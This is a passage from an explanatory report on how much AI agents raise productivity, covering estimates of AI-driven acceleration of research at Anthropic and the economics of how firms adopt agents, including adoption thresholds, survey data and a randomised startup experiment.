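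The figures also help estimate the elasticity. If it were 0, researchers who spent half their time coding before using agents could at most double their code output, however fast the agents were. Kwa finds it implausible that researchers code 114 times as fast and spend only 3.5% of their time on it, and concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. This is higher than the 0.3 Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. Kwa's conclusion depends on the extra code being as useful as the old.

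### How the gain could be below 2x

Agents may write more lines to do the same thing. If their code is twice as long as a person's, eight times as many lines is equivalent to only four times the code a person would have written, and the gain falls to 2x. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their changes were between 1.22 and 2.57 times as long with it. Kwa's central estimate from that wide range is 1.83, which would bring the gain down to about 2.1x.

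Kwa doubts that the wordiness of AI-written code explains much more than a factor of two in the increase in code per person. At Anthropic, code per person was 2.5 times its old level at the end of 2025, when AI already wrote most of the code. It rose to 5.8 times the old level in the next quarter and 8 times in the one after. Newer models would have to be far wordier than the ones they replaced to account for that rise, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't.

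Some of the extra code may also be barely useful. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming how all the tasks in a project depend on one another, and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis as a single check. If five of the eight units of code are like this, and worth a tenth as much as ordinary code, the total is worth 3.5 units and the gain is 1.9x. The formula already assumes that each extra line is worth somewhat less than the one before, so barely useful code lowers the estimate only if its value drops faster than that.

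Researchers may also code more than is good for their research, because working with agents is fun. Other assumptions could make the estimate too low. If AI speeds up the non-coding half of the job by even 1.3x, the gain rises from 2.83x to 3.22x. But when Kwa assumes that AI speeds up important code much less than throwaway code, the result is 2.3x to 2.7x.

Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5x. Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion, and Kwa notes that Claude checked the mathematics but no other person has. The most important assumption is the share of time spent coding before AI, which Kwa bases on what colleagues found reasonable. If that share is 30% instead of 50%, the simple formula gives 1.9x.

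In a March 2026 survey, the median answer from Anthropic's staff was that AI raised their output 4x. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that Anthropic is indifferent between having its current tools and having no AI but having every technical employee do four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, considers that very unlikely. METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a separate staff survey about whether Anthropic's models could automate research, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

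### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Another approach is to measure how fast the laboratory's models improve instead of measuring its code. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models for the work, but no payment.

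METR measured progress with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR offers two explanations for that lower figure. The index may have understated Anthropic's older models, which would make the company's recent progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

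METR judges overall that the pace of progress on well-specified tasks has about doubled, though it would not be surprised if the multiple were 1.3 or 3. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. It thinks other factors probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that attribution because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR disclosed the redactions and listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

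Anthropic has reasons to want both high and low estimates of the speedup from AI. A high estimate advertises its product, but its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put it just below 2 and added that it might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private version's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold.

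Some critics doubt that AI caused the acceleration. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI's models also began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Agents were too weak then to have caused that speed-up. Anthropic's came a year later, so it could be the same one-off gain arriving late. METR partly agrees, since it thinks other factors mattered in late 2025. The dispute is about why the fast pace has continued, and METR's evidence on that question is redacted.

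In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) fitted a different trend to METR's published data points and found that if progress jumped once with Anthropic's larger Mythos models, the rate afterwards was 1.6 to 1.7 times the earlier one. He or she also notes that two of the eleven researchers quoted in the assessment mentioned hiring, one of them as the biggest factor. A third researcher favoured an explanation that didn't involve AI, which Anthropic redacted.

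### Why faster models don't measure faster researchers

If Anthropic hires twice as many good researchers, its models may improve faster without any individual becoming more productive. Conversely, researchers could become much faster while the models improved only a little faster, because research depends on more than people's time. *My picture of the present in AI* earlier estimated that AI sped up engineering at the leading laboratories by 1.6x but overall progress by only 1.15x to 1.2x.

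Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's result to infer how fast researchers are working. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Models improve because laboratories train them with more computing power and because researchers find better methods. If better methods used to provide 60% of the progress and computing power keeps growing at its old rate, methods have to improve (2 − 0.4) ÷ 0.6 ≈ 2.7 times as fast to double the overall rate of progress.

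Finding better methods takes chips for experiments as well as people's time. Cotra assumes the two matter equally, so the rate of improvement depends on the square root of the researchers' speed. To find better methods 2.7 times as fast with the same chips, researchers would have to work about 7 times as fast. Cotra's own range is 4x to 9x.

This table applies the same steps to METR's other estimates, assuming that AI caused 80% of each acceleration:

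| Model progress compared with before | Part caused by AI | Rate of finding better methods | Implied researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times (lowest alternative) | 1.08 times | 1.1 times | 1.3x |
| 1.4 times (all developers included) | 1.32 times | 1.5 times | 2.4x |
| 1.9 times (main estimate) | 1.72 times | 2.2 times | 4.8x |
| 2.9 times (highest alternative) | 2.52 times | 3.5 times | 12x |

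METR got a range of estimates by varying its analysis, and that range allows almost any gain people have claimed for AI, from marginal to twelvefold. Cotra suggests the true speedup may now be about 10x, because good ideas get harder to find and researchers have to work ever faster to keep up the same pace. Anthropic staff have informally reported a similar figure, 12x, but the agreement is weak support because the calculation is so sensitive to the choice of analysis and self-reports have been so unreliable.

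The same calculation, run from researcher speed to model progress, shows how much of a gain is lost. If researchers are 2.8 times as fast, as in Kwa's simplest case, they find better methods 1.7 times as fast, and models improve about 1.4 times as fast. Kwa's figure covers only coding, and only up to June, so it doesn't contradict METR's larger one. AI may also help in ways this calculation leaves out. If models choose better experiments, as the TasteVal results suggest, the same chips produce more progress, so a smaller speedup in people's work would explain the same progress.

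### How far a laboratory's gains carry over

Agents do best at work that is easy to check, and much of a laboratory's work is. Tests can show whether a program trains a model faster, and a benchmark gives a score within hours. METR's conclusion covers only well-specified tasks, and Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, doubts how well it applies to more complex work. Epoch AI similarly warned that the earlier acceleration of 2024 may not have extended to tasks whose answers are hard to verify. A firm that designs chips or trades shares by algorithm also has plenty of checkable work, so it may gain more from agents than a firm that sells advice.

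Laboratories also employ people who know the models well and expect to rearrange their jobs around them. Quiroz-Gutierrez describes a team at Anthropic that wrote short texts for the company's website. When AI took over the writing in spring 2026, the team moved to writing instructions and tests for Claude. Anthropic employees who had been at the company for at least a year were 50% more likely to change departments in a given month than in 2025. Reorganising around AI requires such moves, but they are easier at a company that is growing and has other work for people to do. Anthropic's code is also fairly new, and at the company that He and colleagues studied, developers gained much more in new code than in old.

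Staff at AI laboratories get new models before other firms do. Anthropic's code output rose from 2.5 to 5.8 times its old level in early 2026, when staff were already using Mythos Preview, a model whose documentation Anthropic published in April. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that adding unreleased models raised the estimate of Anthropic's acceleration from about 1.7 times to 1.9. Other firms get similar models some months later, so the wait delays their gains more than it reduces them. But access to good models isn't enough for large gains. *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Google DeepMind, itself a leading laboratory, gained much less than its rivals, partly because it made poorer use of AI.

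Few other firms could match the laboratories' spending on AI. According to dprkay's reading of a chart from OpenAI, the company's researchers at the 90th percentile used about $7,500 worth of tokens a day by mid-August 2026. Over a month of working days, that is more than 180 times the $856 per developer that He and colleagues' company spent on Claude Code. This compares a heavy user with an average one, and tokens probably cost OpenAI far less than their listed price. Even at a tenth of that price, the researcher's tokens would cost about 18 times as much. A firm that pays the full price would have to stop adding agents much sooner, once another agent costs more than its work is worth.

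The simplest difference is how much of the job is coding. Suppose a job at an insurance company involved spending a tenth of the time on coding before AI, and agents then raised code output eightfold. By Kwa's formula, the overall gain would be 8^0.1, or 1.23x.

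## How uneven gains decide which firms adopt agents, and how fast

An insurance company that would gain 1.23x from agents has less reason to adopt them than a software company that would gain 2x. Economists have long used differences like this to explain why useful technologies spread slowly, even among firms that know about them and calculate the gains correctly.

### The threshold for adopting

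In 1957 the economist Zvi Griliches showed that American farmers adopted hybrid corn soonest and fastest in the regions where it was most profitable. Paul David applied similar reasoning to mechanical reapers in 1966. A reaper cost the same on any farm but saved more labour on a big one, so David calculated the smallest farm on which buying one paid off. That threshold fell from about 46 acres of grain in the early 1850s to about 35 within a few years, because wages rose relative to the price of a reaper.

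A firm deciding whether to set up agents can use the same rule. It should go ahead if:

(yearly labour saving − yearly running cost) × years allowed for payback > set-up cost

Suppose two software firms can each use agents to do 40% of their work twice as fast, which saves 20% of their labour. That saving is worth $4m a year to a firm with a $20m payroll and $200,000 to one with a $1m payroll. Each firm would have to spend $1m on security checks, connections to company data and training, and wants to recover it within a year. Ignoring running costs, the large firm adopts agents at once, while the small one waits until set-up costs fall to $200,000.

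The example now includes two restaurant businesses, where agents can double the speed of only 4% of the work, such as bookkeeping. In this version, the set-up cost also halves every two years.

| Firm | Payroll | Work done twice as fast | Yearly saving | Adopts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software firm | $20m | 40% | $4m | at once |
| Restaurant chain | $20m | 4% | $400,000 | after 2.6 years |
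| Small software firm | $1m | 40% | $200,000 | after 4.6 years |
| Single restaurant | $1m | 4% | $20,000 | after 11.3 years |

Adoption takes more than eleven years, although all four owners are equally well informed and nobody resists change. The restaurant chain also adopts before the small software firm, even though the software firm would save ten times as much per dollar of payroll.

A one-year payback is a strict requirement, and the small software firm would break even at today's price if it allowed five years. Waiting a year may still be better, because the firm would give up $200,000 in savings but pay about $290,000 less for set-up.

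Small firms can also share the cost. Later historians pointed out that some farmers bought reapers together or hired someone who owned one, so farm size limited adoption less than David calculated. A company that sells bookkeeping software to 10,000 restaurants can likewise set up an agent once and spread the cost over all of them.

### What early adopters can tell us about later ones

In the first two years of the example, a researcher would find one adopter, saving 20% of its labour. After three years, there would be two adopters saving 11% on average, although the gain at each firm had not changed. Applying the early figure to all four businesses would give an estimate nearly double the true average.

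Early results can also understate later gains. The small software firm adopts later than the restaurant chain and gains far more, so the average gain rises again when it adopts. Early adopters' gains are larger than later adopters' if firms differ mainly in how much agents help them, and may be smaller if firms differ mainly in size.

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the US, UK, Germany and Australia and found more AI use at younger and more productive firms. Comparing users with non-users would therefore credit AI with some of the productivity that those firms already had. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI use in organisations, describes a study of EU and US firms from 2019 to 2024 that estimated that AI raised labour productivity by about 4%. The gains were mostly at large firms, so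 a small firm can't assume it would gain as much.

### Who uses AI now

Official statistics mostly cover AI of any kind, so they give only a rough idea of who uses agents. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, commissioned in early 2025, did cover agents, and found that 16% of firms used AI and 7% of those used agents, or about 1% of all firms. In early 2026 the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) repeated the survey with 3,503 telephone interviews. AI use had doubled to 32%, and was 45% among real estate firms, according to *Nearly half of real estate businesses now use AI, government survey finds* (Ingham, 2026).

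Larger firms and firms that mainly handle information use AI most. The US figures below come from the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), and the UK figures come from the Office for National Statistics (ONS).

| Firms using AI | US, May 2026 | UK, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest firms | under 20% (up to 4 staff) | 28% (up to 9 staff) |
| Firms with 250 or more staff | 37% | 49% |
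| Information and communication | 39.7% | 58% |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | not given |
| Retail | about 14% | not given |
| Construction | not given | 13% |

In May, 19.8% of US firms used AI, up only slightly since December. Most firms are tiny, though, and *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) calculates from the same Census survey that the 18% of firms using AI in the winter employed 32% of workers. Between 50% and 60% of very large firms in information, professional services and finance used it. Among UK firms with at least ten staff, the share using AI rose from about 12% in late 2023 to 35%.

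The threshold account predicts the gap between large and small firms, but the gap would appear even if set-up cost nothing. Suppose every team of 25 people has a 5% chance of using AI, and a firm counts as a user if at least one team does. A firm with one team has a 5% chance of counting, and a firm with ten has a 40% chance. The ONS data give this explanation some support. Among firms that use AI, 17% of the smallest say they use it extensively, compared with 9% of the largest, though managers of large firms were often unsure.

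Most use is also narrow. In the US, 57% of the firms that use AI do so in three or fewer business functions, such as marketing or IT. Among British firms that use AI and have ten or more staff, only 10% call their use extensive.

Other sources give much higher adoption rates. Yotzov and colleagues found that 69% of firms used AI, and FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports that over half of the businesses in an index of corporate card spending were paying for it in September 2026. The index comes from one payments company, Ramp, whose customers may not be typical. Executives may also count any use anywhere in the firm as adoption, and employees often use AI without telling the firm. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that 18% of US firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025, while 41% of people said they used generative AI for work.

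In the card data, adoption depends much more on a firm's industry than on its size. This makes sense for subscriptions, which need almost no set-up, so a firm only has to decide whether the tool saves more than it costs to run. That depends on the kind of work the firm does rather than how many people it employs. Agents that need access to a firm's systems still have to pass security checks, so size probably matters more for them.

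### The productivity J-curve

Much of the set-up for agents is time staff spend on training and reorganisation, so measured productivity can follow a J-curve, falling at first and rising later. The threshold rule leaves this out because it treats set-up as a single expense.

Suppose 100 people produce 100 units a month. In the first year, ten of them work on reorganisation and output drops to 90. In the second year, five still do, but agents have made the other 95 10% more productive, so output is 104.5. In the third year, everyone is back at their usual work and 25% more productive, so output is 125. A study covering only the first year would find a 10% loss.

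Economists disagree about what causes the dip. As Imas explains, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson emphasise mismeasurement. If the ten people had built a machine, statisticians would have counted it as output, but they don't count a better procedure. On this view, the firm is producing more than its figures show. Alternatively, reorganising may disrupt the work, so that the firm actually produces less.

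McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, found evidence of real disruption in US Census surveys of manufacturers for 2017 and 2021. About 23% of plants used some AI by 2021, for purposes such as quality control, maintenance and sales forecasting. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs, including equipment and labour). Plants using AI also held more half-finished goods, as we'd expect if production had become less smooth.

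McElheran and colleagues then used a statistical method that tries to isolate the effect of AI from the reasons plants adopted it, and the estimated loss grew to about 44%. They apply that figure only to plants on the margin of adopting, not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted anyway. The estimate still deserves caution because it is 33 times as large as the one from the simple comparison and the paper is preliminary.

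The later gains were smaller but spread over several years. Among younger plants, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity from 2017 to 2021. Older plants had most of the losses, and about half of their loss came from abandoning management practices that had worked well, such as regular reviews of production targets. McElheran and colleagues count only businesses that survived, so the average gain leaves out any that adopted AI and then closed.

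These were prediction systems in factories, from before chatbots, so the size of the dip is weak evidence about agents. Johnston and colleagues expect agents to be easier to adapt to than earlier technologies. Factories got little from electricity until they replaced a central power source with small motors and rearranged the floor around them, which required new buildings and equipment. A firm can try a new way of working with agents for a week and drop it. But when older factories adopted prediction systems, much of their productivity loss came from abandoning habits rather than from equipment. A software team that stops reviewing code carefully could make the same mistake quickly and at little expense.

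A J-curve can also arise without spending on reorganisation if better models add little until they are reliable enough to run a longer chain of steps, as in Demirer and colleagues' theory of chaining.

### Stalled rollouts and national productivity

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses had risen 2.1% over the year to the third quarter, at the low end of its range over the previous two years. Growth would have been about 3.6% if the full 1.8 percentage points a year that Tamkin and McCrory calculated from Claude conversations had been added to their baseline rate.

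Nobody could detect a small effect in national productivity figures. Suppose firms that employ 32% of workers and produce 32% of output have each become 4% more productive. National productivity would be 1.3% higher, which adds about 0.4 percentage points a year to growth if the gain took three years to arrive. Too many other things move national productivity for anyone to pick out a change that small.

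Shallow use of AI explains the weak productivity figure more simply than a J-curve does, at least outside the largest technology companies. The J-curve explanation requires many firms to be spending heavily on reorganisation that has yet to raise productivity, and most don't seem to be. The Productivity Institute's *Businesses are investing in AI faster than they can make it pay*, published in October 2026, reports that 89% of organisations use AI somewhere but only a quarter have changed how they work to make the most of it. Most workers use AI for no more than one or two hours a week. About 46% of organisations have got past pilot projects, and 6% of firms get at least 5% of their profits from AI.

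The Productivity Institute drew on international research in its work for Bytes Technology Group, an IT company with an interest in firms spending more. The institute's figures for software developers closely match those in Demirer, Musolff and Yang's study of public GitHub activity, so they are probably not independent evidence.

In *AI's anti-change agents*, Peck (2026) describes a private dinner where one participant had inherited a $10m AI bill with no clear account of what the firm had got for it. Brian Elliott, of a workplace consulting firm, said that in almost every company individuals report gains while the company sees almost none. Some banks are holding back because they fear they would be liable if an agent bought something a customer did not want. Consultants profit from the view that firms need a transformation, and Rob Hornby of AlixPartners told Peck that his firm was getting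 more business because of it.

Peck also cites data from Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, that show flat revenue per worker at S&P 500 companies outside the seven largest technology firms. Slok concludes that AI has brought those companies no financial payoff, but the data don't establish this, because revenue per worker might have fallen without AI. When Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, nine in ten said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm in the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

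### An experiment in showing firms where to use AI

Part of setting up an AI tool is working out what to use it for. The ONS lists difficulty finding uses among the most common things that stop or delay AI adoption by British firms. In *Mapping AI into Production*, Kim, Kim and Koning (2026) call this the mapping problem and test whether information can reduce it.

Nielsen's *Redesigning Workflows for AI* describes an experiment with 515 startups, typically teams of four, in a three-month online programme for new companies. The researchers randomly assigned 255 of them to a weekly one-hour workshop on how other companies had reorganised their work around AI. The other 260 spent that hour on standard lessons for entrepreneurs, such as how to define their ideal customer. Both groups got about $25,000 in credits and tools from AI companies, plus three hours of technical training a week.

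One of the case studies was of FazeShift, a company that automates collecting payments. Normally a clerk does this in eight steps, moving information between a spreadsheet, accounting software, a bank's website and email. Speeding up one step, such as writing the email, would leave the clerk doing the rest. FazeShift had AI carry out the whole sequence and send only unusual cases to a person.

| Outcome | Startups that saw the case studies, compared with the others |
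|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 8.8 instead of 6.1 (44% more) |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of gaining paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as much |
| Outside investment sought | 39.5% less |
| Demand for labour | no change |

The new uses were mostly in product development and strategy. Buteau reports in *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work* that both groups used AI about equally for research, writing and sales drafts. The extra tasks were internal, such as building products, and the startups didn't contact more customers or investors.

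This is unusually strong evidence because the two groups were formed at random and had the same tools. Since both groups had AI, the 1.9 measures the gain from one set of workshops over another, not the gain from AI itself, so part of it could reflect weaknesses in the standard lessons.

Young companies' revenue is also very uneven, and the gains were largest among the top 10%. If two groups each had 100 startups earning $1,000, and two startups in one group grew to $46,000, that group would earn 1.9 times as much as the other even though its other 98 startups gained nothing. The real gains were probably less lopsided, but the typical startup can't expect to double its revenue. The 12% rise in completed tasks is a better guide to what happened at most startups.

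The startups also had few established procedures to disrupt. McElheran and colleagues found the worst losses at old plants, so a large company that copied FazeShift's method might go through a long dip in productivity before seeing gains. A ten-week experiment would probably be too short to show the recovery.

Still, if a few case studies can save a firm months of searching, set-up should cost less as examples accumulate. Some adoption would then come in waves, because each group of adopters would make it easier for the next to start.

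### Whether organisations or capabilities set the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in their essay on the growing chasm between checkable and open-ended work, also argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of AI's effects more than capability will. The startup experiment supports them, because capability was the same in both groups but the results differed a lot. Buteau reports in *AI delegation is a management choice not a capability test* that a Harvard study of 199 founders found that AI adoption depended as much on their willingness to delegate as on how capable they thought the models were.

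The best evidence that adoption depends on better models and tools, and not only on how firms reorganise, comes from software. Borri and colleagues show that agents' share of the tokens passing through OpenRouter stayed between 8.2% and 8.7% from June to September 2025. Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 at the end of September, and the share then rose every month for a year. Agents used about 200 times as many tokens in September 2026 as a year earlier. Firms could not have reorganised enough in a year to explain that growth, so better models and tools must have mattered. But tokens measure use rather than output, and people who choose among hundreds of models on OpenRouter are probably more willing to switch than most companies.

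Some employers also seem to have reacted quickly. Borri and colleagues estimated each listed US company's exposure to agents from how closely its share price followed agent use. In the six months after the release, growth in job advertisements was 4.7% lower for each standard deviation of exposure, mainly because there were fewer openings for junior staff. The measure is indirect, though, and something else could be affecting both share prices and hiring.

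In the threshold example, the small software firm saves $200,000 when agents double the speed of 40% of its work. If agents did that work instantly, the firm would save $400,000, still too little to justify $1m of set-up. A faster model therefore can't make adoption worthwhile for this firm, but cheaper set-up can. A model that could help the single restaurant with 40% of its work instead of 4% would raise its saving tenfold. Better models matter most when they can take on new kinds of work or need less setting up, for example because an agent can work out a firm's procedures from its existing documents.

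So far the evidence favours Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan for most firms. Hua's developers merged about as many pull requests after moving to a stronger model as before, whereas Kim, Kim and Koning's startups did noticeably better when they had the same models but better ideas about where to use them. The comparison is rough because Hua studied established developers while Kim, Kim and Koning studied new companies, and because Hua's measures could miss larger or better work. Researchers could test the question more directly by giving some firms a stronger model, some help with reorganising, and some both.

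The time firms need to reorganise may stop limiting adoption if new firms, which don't have to reorganise, can replace them. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which AI expertise is easy to copy and human expertise is not. At first, a group of people with complementary skills can outperform AI that is more capable than the average person. Employment changes gradually while AI replaces workers inside firms that combine people and AI. But if AI systems become much better at coordinating with one another, large firms made up mostly of AI can outcompete human firms and take their customers, and the change is sudden.
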